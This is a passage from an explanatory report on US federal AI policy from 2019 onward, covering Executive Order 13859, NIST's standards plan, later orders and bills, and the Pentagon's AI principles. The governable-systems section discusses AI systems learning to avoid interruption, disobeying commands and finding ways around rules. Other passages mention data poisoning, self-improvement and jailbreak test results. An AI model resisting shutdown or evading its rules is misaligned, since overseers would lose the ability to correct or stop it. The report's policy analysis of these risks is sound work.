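# US federal AI policy in 2019: the American AI Initiative, NIST's standards plan, the Pentagon's AI principles and the National Security Commission's interim report

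## The February 2019 executive order and the American AI Initiative

In 2019 the United States government set out its thinking on artificial intelligence (AI) in four documents. In February President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched a federal strategy called the American AI Initiative. In August the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a plan for AI standards. In October the Defense Innovation Board published ethics principles for military AI, and in November the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave Congress an interim report.

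These documents came from bodies with different powers. An executive order is a president's written instruction that federal agencies must carry out. It cannot appropriate money or make new statute, and a later president can revoke it. NIST, a Commerce Department agency, does measurement research and helps industry write technical standards (agreed specifications, vocabularies or test methods), which firms may ignore unless a law or contract requires them. The Defense Innovation Board was a panel of outside advisers whose recommendations the Secretary of Defense could adopt or reject. Congress created the commission, a 15-member body led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, to study AI and national security. Its proposals could take effect only if Congress or the president acted on them.

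Most of the excitement in 2019 was about deep learning. An appendix to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019) describes how engineers run a large set of examples through a many-layered network, calculate the errors in its outputs, adjust its internal parameters, and repeat the cycle hundreds of thousands of times. The method worked well on images, speech and text, which researchers had struggled with for decades. The resulting systems were narrow, built for one task or a limited set of tasks.

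The commission acknowledged several weaknesses in neural networks. A network picks up biases in its training data and may amplify them. Changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice can cause errors. An attacker can make the network malfunction by adding altered examples to its training data, which engineers call data poisoning. Because each decision results from a long series of calculations using numerical weights, people struggle to work out why the network made it.

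The US government was also watching China, which in July 2017 had issued a national plan to become the world leader in AI by 2030. Order 13859 never names China, but it repeatedly refers to "strategic competitors".

### Principles, objectives and deadlines

Trump signed the order on 11 February 2019, and the text appeared three days later as the Federal Register's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its premise is that the United States already leads the world in AI and has to stay there. Five principles follow. The country must

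- drive technological breakthroughs;
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI;
- train workers;
- foster public trust while protecting civil liberties, privacy and American values;
- open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology away from competitors and adversaries.

The order gives agencies six objectives for carrying out these principles: sustained investment in research; better access to federal data, models and computing power; fewer barriers to using AI; standards that minimize vulnerability to attack; training for researchers and users; and an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a White House committee of agency officials, coordinates the initiative. The order sets deadlines for most of the concrete tasks.

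| Due | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (May 2019) | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Ask the public which federal data and models need better access or quality |
| 90 days | Select Committee | Recommend education and workforce measures |
| 120 days (June 2019) | OMB | Update guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code |
| 120 days | National security adviser | Give the president the action plan to protect the US advantage |
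| 180 days (August 2019) | Select Committee | Report on cloud computing for federally funded research |
| 180 days | NIST | Publish a plan for federal work on AI standards |
| 180 days | OMB | Issue a memo on how agencies should regulate AI |
| 180 days after the memo | Agencies with regulatory powers | Send OMB plans to bring themselves into line with it |

The action plan on the US advantage is based on a companion national security memorandum, "Protecting the United States Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Related Critical Technologies", which Trump signed the same day. Once the president approved the plan, every agency that had received the memorandum was to apply it to all its AI work. Officials could classify the plan in full or in part, so outsiders can say little about how well this half of the strategy went. The public half favors both collaboration with foreign partners and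 protection against foreign acquisition, but doesn't settle how far collaboration should go. Nine months later, Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* (2019) still listed as unsettled how far Western companies and researchers should work with foreign counterparts whose AI might be used for repression in their own countries.

The wording of Order 13859 suggests that its drafters worried more about barriers to AI than about its risks. The word "risk" does not appear. "Safe" appears once, in the principle about reducing barriers to safe testing. "Safety" appears three times, always in passages about opening up federal data, models and computing resources. "Barriers" appears five times, three of them in instructions to reduce barriers to the testing or use of AI.

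The order defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", followed by a list that runs from core research to data sets. This is circular, and nobody could use it to decide whether a given product counts as AI. It does make sense as an accounting category, since much of the order concerns how agencies should rank, count and report their spending.

Word counts are limited evidence. The order instructs NIST to plan for standards that support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems", and those three adjectives cover much of what engineers mean by safety. The order therefore does address safety, but leaves it to NIST's plan.

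### Lost leadership, distrust and needless barriers

The order reflects three concerns about what could go wrong with AI: that the United States will lose its lead, that the public will turn against the technology, and that unnecessary rules will keep it out of use. A defender of the order can make a good case for each.

The order's opening section links American leadership in AI to "shaping the global evolution of AI" in keeping with the nation's values. Whoever builds the leading systems and sits on the standards committees has a large say in how everyone else uses those systems, and a country that falls behind through caution has no say in how cautious the leader will be. China had pledged to lead by 2030 and was already using facial recognition for political control, so it was reasonable in 2019 to fear falling behind.

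Distrust can also do lasting damage. Genetically modified crops stalled in much of Europe because the public rejected them, regardless of what regulators' scientists concluded, and AI could stall too after a few scandals over privacy or bias. If a program that reads medical scans does better than the doctors it assists, each year it waits for approval also harms patients, though no one will be able to identify them. The AI systems of 2019 were narrow, and experienced regulators already oversaw cars, aircraft, medical devices and credit. New general AI rules would have had to cover a technology whose failures researchers were still cataloguing.

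The trouble is mostly with the second worry, public distrust, because people can fully trust a system that is biased or easy to fool. The fourth principle protects civil liberties and privacy "in order to fully realize the potential of AI technologies", which makes protection a means to adoption. The order leaves the separate question of whether the systems deserve trust to NIST, whose standards would be voluntary. Only the regulatory agencies could issue binding rules, and their approach depended on the memo that OMB was to write.

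### The memo on regulation, from draft to M-21-06

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the budget and reviews agencies' regulations, until August 2019 to issue a final memorandum on regulating AI. To help ensure public trust, he required OMB to release a draft to the public first. OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) appeared on 13 January 2020, five months after the final text was due. The *DRAFT Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* covered only narrow AI developed and used outside the federal government.

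OMB's director, Vought (2020), issued the final version, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (M-21-06), on 17 November 2020, more than 15 months late and two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. It gave agencies ten principles to weigh before regulating: public trust, public participation, scientific integrity, risk assessment and management, benefits and costs, flexibility, fairness, transparency, safety and security, and coordination between agencies. It also gave them four alternatives to regulation: guidance for a particular sector, pilot programs with waivers from existing rules, voluntary standards, and voluntary frameworks. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *The Government's Momentum in Ensuring Dominance in AI Continues* (2020) that innovation and growth were the top priority.

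The memo includes a principle on risk, a word that does not appear in the order. Vought told agencies that they need not mitigate every foreseeable risk, because every activity involves trade-offs. They should determine which risks are acceptable and which could bring unacceptable harm, or harm whose expected costs exceed the expected benefits, and should regulate in proportion to the consequences if a system fails. They should also compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, since a flawed system may still be an improvement on a worse one. He said more bluntly that agencies must avoid a precautionary approach that holds AI to an impossibly high standard, because society would then lose the benefits and the country might lose its lead.

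This is sound as ordinary regulatory economics, and it works well enough for a lending algorithm, because a regulator can collect figures on wrongful refusals and defaults. It works much less well for rare or novel failures. When nobody has yet seen a harm, regulators have to guess how likely and severe it is, and a standing instruction against precaution tilts their guess toward deployment. In *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, the think tank Brookings called the guidance reasoned and its scope reasonable, but worried about its long-term effect on regulation. Timing was a more practical problem. In *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, the law firm Wiley pointed out that the light-touch memo pushed the agencies' planning into the next administration.

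### The objection that there was no new money

The order aimed to keep the country in the lead, but it could not fund more research. The commission thought it a sound policy framework but complained that it and the related steps "do not provide additional resources". The figures in the commission's report support this complaint. For fiscal 2020, the administration requested $973 million for AI research and development outside defense. Within that field, the request for core AI research was less than 2 percent above the estimated level for 2019. The National Science Foundation, which manages 85 percent of federal funding for academic computer science, would have needed to double its budget for basic AI research just to fund the most highly qualified proposals it was receiving. The administration's 2020 budget also proposed to cut total federal research and development by 5 percent and basic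 research by 10 percent.

Part of the administration's answer was in the order itself. Only Congress can appropriate money, but a president can tell agencies to treat AI as a research priority when they draw up their budgets. Section 4 does this and requires agencies to report each year which programs the priority covers and what they will cost. The $973 million also excludes defense spending, which includes a $2 billion, five-year program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, though that program dates from 2018 and did not result from the order. In February 2020 the White House proposed doubling non-defense spending on AI research by fiscal 2022.

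The timing also weakens the 2 percent figure as evidence against the order. The 2020 request went to Congress in March 2019, a month after Trump signed the order, and agencies had finished most of their budget calculations long before then. A narrower objection remains, because the Initiative's first budget gave AI a slightly larger share of a research total that Trump wanted to cut, and a country afraid of losing its lead would not obviously start that way.

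### What agencies carried out

Lawrence, Cui and Ho, three researchers at Stanford, examined whether federal agencies had carried out the order. Stanford HAI published their results in December 2022 as *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, and a peer-reviewed version, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, followed in 2023. The researchers extracted 45 requirements from Order 13859 and two 2020 measures on the government's own use of AI, Executive Order 13960 and the AI in Government Act. Between late October and mid-November 2022, they searched public sources for proof that agencies had met each requirement, and they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was ambiguous.

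The researchers could verify that about 27 percent of the requirements had been implemented. They found that agencies had failed to implement 16 percent, and they could not determine the status of the remaining 58 percent. Order 13859 did better than the other two, with 39 percent implemented, 4 percent not implemented and 57 percent unknown. These figures follow the paper's text and arithmetic, because its summary table swaps the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented", which makes the order look like a near-total failure. The successes include NIST's standards plan, delivered on time in August 2019, and the priority for AI in research budgets. Much else was late. The report on cloud computing was about 16 months overdue, and the notice asking the public about federal data was about two months overdue.

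Agencies did worst on the regulatory plans due in May 2021. Lawrence and colleagues looked for plans from 41 agencies and found five, from the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Agency for International Development. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section. Health and Human Services took the exercise seriously, listing 11 statutes under which it could regulate AI, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned actions. The Department of Transportation, which oversees both aviation and car safety, had not published a plan.

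The figure of 88 percent non-compliance may be too harsh. The order never named the agencies it covered, so the researchers asked a member of the Select Committee and, when they got no answer, settled on 41 themselves. The order also required agencies only to send their plans to OMB. The memo told them to post the plans publicly, so an agency could have written a plan that the researchers had no way to find. The deadline fell four months into Joe Biden's presidency, so the neglect was not all Trump's. None of this explains the silence from Transportation. The researchers blame thin expertise, weak leadership and vague mandates. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, which returned to the subject in January 2025, described the earlier record as "weak and inconsistent".

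The order treated needless rules as a main threat, so the first step was to find out which rules existed and which got in the way. But nearly two years after the memo, only a handful of agencies had shown any sign of having done so.

### The order's standing, and the White House orders of 2025 and 2026

Order 13859 and M-21-06 both appear to be still in force. Biden left the order in place and in October 2023 issued a much longer one, Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025. Three days later, in the Trump administration's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he directed officials to identify what agencies had done under it and to revise two 2024 OMB memos. Neither Order 13859 nor M-21-06 was among the documents he targeted. Congress had already given the federal strategy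 a basis in statute, which no president can revoke, through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

That statute also contains a usable definition of AI, which Trump adopted in January 2025 in place of the 2019 order's definition, which was based on "Federal investments". In September 2026 he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). His science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

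The newer orders repeat the three worries of 2019 in stronger language. The first order referred to leadership, while the January 2025 order refers to "global AI dominance". The December 2025 order against state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025) describes a race with adversaries and calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It uses the word "safety" once, in an exception for state laws that protect children.

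The order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not contain the words "safe" or "safety" and uses "risk" only in the compound "insider-risk", though the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does promise the "best and safest tech". But Trump used the order to set up a process that has no counterpart in 2019. The National Security Agency is to use a classified test of models' skill at cyber operations to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The concern in 2019 was attacks on AI systems, and by 2026 it also included attacks carried out with them.

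Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw the order as a sharp change. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service saw more continuity, because the order still relied on voluntary evaluation and partnership with industry. It also saw an apparent shift from AI safety, meaning aligning systems with human values, to AI security, meaning protecting them from outside threats. The order's text mostly supports the Congressional Research Service's reading. Developers can decline to take part, and the order expressly bars using its frontier-model section to create any mandatory license or pre-release approval. The administration's conduct fits this reading less well. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration had required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access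 to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

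## NIST's plan: safety as something to be measured and standardized

Order 13859 left NIST to work out what would make an AI system deserve the public's trust. NIST responded with *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan it submitted on 9 August 2019, a day before the deadline. NIST treated safety as a property that engineers should define, measure and write into standards. Its press release, *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*, describes the agency as nonregulatory, so NIST could not compel companies to act.

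NIST began on 1 May with a public request for information, which drew 97 comments. More than 400 people joined a workshop on 30 May, about half of them by webcast. NIST published a draft on 2 July, took comments until 19 July, and heard from more than 40 organizations. NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists mostly companies, trade associations and federal offices. Research groups concerned with the long-term dangers of AI sent a single joint submission.

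### Trustworthiness as a set of qualities

The order treats trust mainly as a public attitude. NIST used "trustworthiness" for qualities of the systems, and listed seven that standards should cover: accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. Engineers could already measure some of these in 2019. For example, they could measure an image classifier's accuracy by counting its correct labels on pictures not used to train it, and its resiliency by altering the pictures and recording how far the count fell. There was no agreed unit for explainability. NIST listed safety both under trustworthiness and as a separate area for standards, but never defined it.

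The plan names nine areas in which AI needs standards. For each, NIST recorded whether a standards body had already approved any and judged how ready the area was for more.

| Area | Approved standards in 2019 | Ready for new standards? |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and terminology; data and knowledge; human interactions; metrics; networking; performance testing | Some | Yes |
| Safety; risk management | Some | At an early stage, needs research |
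| Trustworthiness | None | Partly; explainability and security need research |

The middle column makes the field look more mature than it was. Standards bodies had written many of the existing documents for other technologies, and NIST's example under risk management is a 2018 standard on information security. The main international committee on AI standards, founded in 2017, had published three documents, all about big data.

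NIST also told agencies how deeply they could get involved. An agency can monitor a standards effort, participate by commenting on drafts, influence it by supplying expertise and working with the main players, or lead it by running the committee or editing the text. The plan then makes four recommendations to the federal government:

- coordinate its standards work, with a designated coordinator and trained staff;
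- promote research on how to build trustworthiness into standards;
- expand partnerships with companies and universities;
- promote American priorities abroad and share information with like-minded countries.

Trump had also told NIST to identify the standards organizations that agencies should join. An appendix to the plan lists the AI projects of several organizations. NIST deliberately gave none of them priority and left each agency to choose according to its needs.

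### The case for measuring first

A regulator will struggle to require a quality in terms that a company can follow if nobody can measure it. NIST borrowed an example from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. If the law requires transparency from software that helps judges reach decisions, nobody can tell whether a system complies, or whether it does better than a rival, until someone defines transparency and a way to measure it.

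NIST had a good record with this approach. Since 1992 its Text Retrieval Conference has given research groups the same documents and search tasks and scored their results with the same metrics. More than 250 groups have taken part, and the program helped revive research on information retrieval. NIST also designed tests that buyers use to compare emergency-response robots. Both programs were voluntary. NIST conceded that each covers only its own domain.

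NIST also warned that a standard written too early may not fit the technology and can hold back innovation, while one written too late cannot displace products that already dominate the market. CLEVER, a score listed in the plan's appendix, illustrates the first risk. It estimates how much someone must alter an input before a neural network misclassifies it. A rule requiring a good CLEVER score would have looked sensible in 2019 but would have been nearly useless for the chatbots of 2023, which people trick with ordinary sentences.

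Companies had their own reasons to prefer voluntary standards. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents more than 65 technology firms, argued in its *Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards"* (2019) that if an agency mandates one standard, it may rule out the product that best fits its needs, shut out competitors and raise costs. ITI complained that procurement officers often cite standards without understanding what they are for, and wanted agencies to accept a range of standards.

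People who worried more about safety had no ready alternative. *NIST draft plan for AI standards development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged readers to send NIST comments about safety, but its author did not know what perspective would suit a standards board.

Later events in Europe gave some support to NIST's position. The European Union passed a binding AI Act in 2024 and left much of the technical detail to standards bodies. Those bodies fell behind, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

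### What voluntary standards leave open

NIST itself raised one of the main objections. Commenters broadly agreed that standards had to address social and ethical considerations, but NIST doubted "whether there is yet sufficient scientific and technical basis" for writing such provisions. It also listed safety and risk management among the areas that most needed research first. Waiting for measurements makes sense only if someone is making progress on them, but the plan sets no dates or budgets for that research, and companies could keep deploying systems in the meantime.

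The law also requires many things that nobody can measure precisely. Drivers must take reasonable care, and courts decide afterwards whether they did. Drug regulators weigh the evidence on each new medicine before it goes on sale. The lack of a good metric is a strong argument against a rule with a numerical pass mark, but a much weaker one against liability or licensing. A reviewer from the Transportation Security Administration asked, on a copy of NIST's July draft, whether the standards would include assigning liability, which the final plan does not discuss.

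A sentence in NIST's July draft left the owners of AI systems to decide how much risk was acceptable. In a joint submission, the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) asked NIST to strike the sentence because it ignored the people outside the company who bear the consequences. NIST kept it, but added users alongside owners and specified that they decide "within existing regulations and policies". That wording limited carmakers, who already had a safety regulator, much more than companies whose products no agency oversaw.

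The same groups had more success when they asked NIST to record a consensus that standards should help AI systems work in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles. The final plan contains their proposed sentence word for word. The groups pointed out that the United States had already endorsed this idea at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. Under the OECD's AI principles of May 2019, which are not legally binding, AI systems should pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions, and developers and operators should keep systems traceable and manage risk at every stage.

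Some commenters wanted standards to cover more of what companies do. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton (2019) noted that the draft called for tools to examine systems' outputs, and said NIST could also set standards for how developers build those systems. A privacy reviewer at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2019) wanted tools that support regular audits of whether safeguards work.

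Voluntary standards can become binding when agencies write them into regulations and contracts, as NIST explained. States can use them as well. Colorado in 2024 and Texas in 2025 passed AI laws that offered companies a legal defense if they followed NIST's later guidance on risk. At the federal level, though, an agency has to be willing to act, and most agencies never published the regulatory plans the White House had requested.

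In 2024, the Center for Data Innovation urged NIST to work with other agencies on well-defined objectives for safety and trust, which would then guide its technical standards (Omaar, Prabhakar and Cory, 2024, *Comments to NIST on Developing AI Standards and International Engagement*). Tests can measure how often a system fails, but someone with legal authority has to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

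### Long-term safety in the research plan

In June 2019, seven weeks before NIST finished its standards plan, the White House published an update to the federal plan for AI research. According to EPIC's *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019), the update kept seven recommendations from 2016 and added one on partnerships outside government. Outside experts had endorsed every part of the older plan and asked for more attention to trustworthy AI, according to the landing page for *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) from NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research.

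The fourth strategy concerns safety and security. It keeps four difficulties from 2016:

- AI systems meet conditions that their designers never considered.
- Systems that go on learning after deployment may behave unpredictably.
- The goals that programmers write down may differ from the goals they intended.
- The way people respond to a system can make it more or less safe.

The new material from 2019 is mainly about attacks. Researchers had learned how attackers can alter a model's inputs, poison its training data and extract private information from it, but they still had no good technical solutions.

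The update also keeps, word for word, the passage on long-term safety and value alignment (the match between a system's goals and people's) from NITRD's 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The passage warns that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software substantially rewrites itself without human programmers. It calls for research on systems that check their own behavior against their designers' original goals, ways to confine a system during evaluation, methods for inferring what users value, and value frameworks that provably survive self-modification.

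So the Trump administration did not drop the subject, but none of the new programs the update lists under this strategy addresses systems that modify themselves. Those programs deal with automated vehicles, attacks on AI and the Pentagon's general commitment to AI safety.

NIST's plan does not discuss value alignment or the dangers of self-improvement. One appendix quotes a dictionary definition of AI that mentions self-improvement, but only as a function associated with human intelligence. Another appendix lists a standards project on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, which is the closest the plan comes to the subject. NIST could reasonably defend the omission, because nobody in 2019 could have written a useful test for software that rewrites its own goals. But the omission also shows the main weakness of measuring first. A danger that appears only in more capable systems may arrive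 before anyone can measure it, and the plan offers only more research in that case.

### From the plan to CAISI

Congress soon turned NIST's approach into a legal mandate. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill, gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In comments on an early draft, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, called the framework a "soft law alternative" and hoped the final text would emphasize unlikely, long-term, high-impact outcomes.

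NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its list of trustworthy qualities includes privacy and fairness, which were not among the seven in the 2019 plan. It also advises organizations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. This advice is far stronger than anything in the 2019 plan, but it is still optional, and NIST left each organization to set its own tolerance for risk.

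In November 2023 the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before release. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it toward demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its agreements with companies remained voluntary.

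CAISI's work suggests that NIST was right to expect progress on measurement. In September 2025, CAISI reported on tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. This is a clear, useful measurement of one kind of safety, but no federal rule established what percentage would be acceptable.

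Formal standards have come more slowly. By 2025 NIST was writing early versions itself, which it calls "zero drafts", to speed up the work of the standards bodies. Richards (2025) commented for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on a zero draft about how to document datasets and models, a fairly basic matter to be working on six years after the plan. In March 2026 outside groups, including the Future of Life Institute (*NIST RFI Response Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026), were answering another NIST request for information, about the security of AI agents.

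### Binding rules and the bills of December 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. The publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also houses NIST. They would also set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

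The three proposals differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to rely heavily on evaluations and its own judgment. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

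Opponents can reuse much of NIST's argument from 2019. Models change within months, so any fixed standard would soon be outdated, and an official with a poor test could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. This is a serious problem for the MONITOR Act, which depends on officials judging a model correctly before it is widely used. It is less of a problem for the liability part of the SAFE AI Act, because courts can assess harm after it happens without a standard for every model. But liability comes too late if the harm is catastrophic, and the developer may be unable to pay for it.

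The case for waiting was stronger in 2019, when NIST found no approved standards for trustworthiness and the government had no center for testing advanced models. The government now has such a center, and voluntary access gives the public little protection against a developer that refuses to take part. The SAFE AI Act would still allow time to prepare, since most of its measures would start 18 months after passage.

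## The Defense Innovation Board's principles for military AI

NIST wrote its plan for agencies and companies that could ignore it, but the Defense Department could order its own staff to follow rules on AI. By 2018, the department also had a practical reason to want such rules.

Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for military AI partly because of a dispute over Project Maven, an early Pentagon program that used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on it. In a letter quoted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, they refused to help with military surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes". Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. According to *Pentagon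 Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), defense leaders knew they depended on Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more refusals. Mattis was also responding to a growing campaign for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, later said that if the principles had existed when Maven began, "maybe we would have had a different outcome" (The Malaysian Insight, 2020). That seems optimistic, because the protesters objected to the purpose of the work, which no principle about bias or testing would have changed.

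The Department of Defense promised principles for military AI in its first AI strategy, which it wrote in 2018 and released on 12 February 2019. In its announcement, *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019), the department linked the strategy to the order Trump had signed the day before. One of the strategy's five pillars was "Leading in military ethics and AI safety". Under this pillar, the department planned research on reliable and explainable AI, international guidelines for military AI, and the use of AI to reduce civilian casualties.

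### The 15-month study

The Defense Innovation Board began work on the principles in July 2018 under Eric Schmidt, who also chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Its *AI Principles*, published in October 2019, describes three expert roundtables, held at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and two public listening sessions. A government shutdown forced the board to cancel the public session at Harvard.

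The board consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. Its guests included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI), human rights specialists, retired generals, an organizer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Klare. The board then held a classified "red team" session to check its draft principles against current intelligence on how AI might be used in war, and a tabletop exercise to test them in realistic policy scenarios. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians also questioned the draft, looking for ways it might interfere with operations.

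The board unanimously approved the final text of its principles on 31 October 2019, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). A few days later, the National Security Commission praised the principles in its interim report.

### Four of the principles, applied to a drone camera

The Defense Innovation Board assumed that the Constitution, the law of war and existing weapons reviews already applied to AI, so it wanted principles only for what was new about AI. In a longer supporting document, it pointed out that AI systems make mistakes no person would make. For example, an image classifier can mistake a turtle for a rifle.

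Suppose engineers train a system to identify armed people in drone video, using footage of desert towns in summer. A commander then uses it over a mountain valley in winter, where villagers in heavy coats carry firewood and shovels through snow. Because the training data contained nothing like this, the system marks some of the villagers as armed.

**Responsible.** People should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for how the department develops and uses AI, and for the outcomes. The board described three layers of responsibility: the people who design, buy and test a system, the commanders and operators who use it, and the courts and governments that deal with violations. Borrowing a test from theories of consent, it said a commander's choice must be voluntary, intentional and informed. The commander in the valley can't make an informed choice without being told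 that all the footage came from deserts. The board also worried that the government's practice of shielding some contractors from liability might encourage them to take more risks.

**Equitable.** The department should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. The board avoided the word "fair" because the Pentagon seeks an unfair advantage in combat. It also wanted some bias, such as making a system especially good at picking out enemy fighters. It expected this principle to matter most outside combat, such as in software that helps choose whom to promote. But the principle also matters in combat, because a system's errors fall on people whose clothes and tools were missing from its training footage.

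**Traceable.** Technical experts should understand how a system was built and how it works, and others should be able to audit its methods, data sources and design documents. The board recommended "datasheets" that record where a dataset came from, when, and what it should be used for. A datasheet for the recognizer's dataset would show that it had no winter footage, so engineers would know where to start looking. The board also suggested logging who used a system and why, and regularly probing the system with hypothetical cases. Small drones have little storage for such records, so engineers would have to decide what to keep.

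**Reliable.** Each system should have an explicit domain of use, and the department should test its safety, security and robustness within that domain for as long as it is in service. If the domain is desert terrain in summer, the recognizer could pass every test and still fail in the valley, so the principle protects the villagers only if someone checks the domain before sending the drone. The board admitted that standard testing methods are insufficient for systems that keep learning after deployment, and it thought adequate testing of large groups of interacting AI systems "may in fact be impossible".

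Several of these are qualities that NIST had listed under trustworthiness. The fifth principle, "governable", goes further than NIST's plan did.

### Governable systems and the off switch

A governable system does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and allows "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if it behaves in unintended ways. In the valley, the recognizer should detect that the images differ from its training data and either ask a human operator for guidance or stop. This is hard to build because a neural network can give a confident answer about a picture unlike any it was trained on.

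The board's main worry was escalation. It described a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market, where trading programs can react to one another so fast that prices collapse before anyone understands why. Two countries' military systems could similarly escalate a conflict by responding to each other's moves as if they were attacks. Leaders normally get out of a crisis through political or diplomatic steps, which the board called off-ramps, but these take time to work out and communicate, and machines acting in seconds could leave too little of it.

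The board suggested military equivalents of the automatic trading halts that stock exchanges use when prices hit preset thresholds. The department could limit the type or amount of force a system may use, keep AI cyber systems separate from one another, or require several layers of authorization. These measures don't depend on the AI detecting its own mistakes. If a drone's image recognition system mistakes a shovel for a rifle, it may also fail to detect that its result is unreliable, but a limit on what the drone may do would still apply.

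The board added the words "human or automated" late in the drafting. According to Klare, an earlier draft called only for the ability to disengage or deactivate misbehaving systems, and some members argued that this left too much to chance. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* describes a public debate over whether people should be able to turn off an AI weapon after activating it. A weapon slow enough for a person to interrupt might be too slow to be useful. The board decided to require an off switch but allow a machine to operate it.

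The board did not require that people be able to disable every AI system completely. In a footnote to the principle, it reasoned that the military already uses weapons it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, so holding AI to a stricter standard could constrain the department. In the same footnote, the board described concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands" as not unreasonable. These are concerns about loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

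There is good reason to hold AI systems to a stricter standard than existing weapons. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but its flight is short and its path predictable, whereas an AI system might operate for weeks and change its behavior as it learns.

Learning also complicates the switch itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. If an interruption reduces its reward, it may learn to avoid being interrupted. The board cited 2016 work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that some learning programs can be designed so that interruptions don't distort what they learn. Their mathematical result applied to particular algorithms and left open how to get the same property in a complicated military system. According to CSET, board member Danny Hillis told the October meeting that systems he tried to govern kept "discovering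 very tricky ways around the rules".

### Naval reactors and the twelve recommendations

The board cited the Navy's nuclear-powered ships as evidence that the department could manage dangerous technology. The ships had traveled more than 162 million miles and operated for over 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or marine life. The board wanted the same culture of safety and precision for AI, but stressed that it was not proposing to put AI in charge of anything nuclear.

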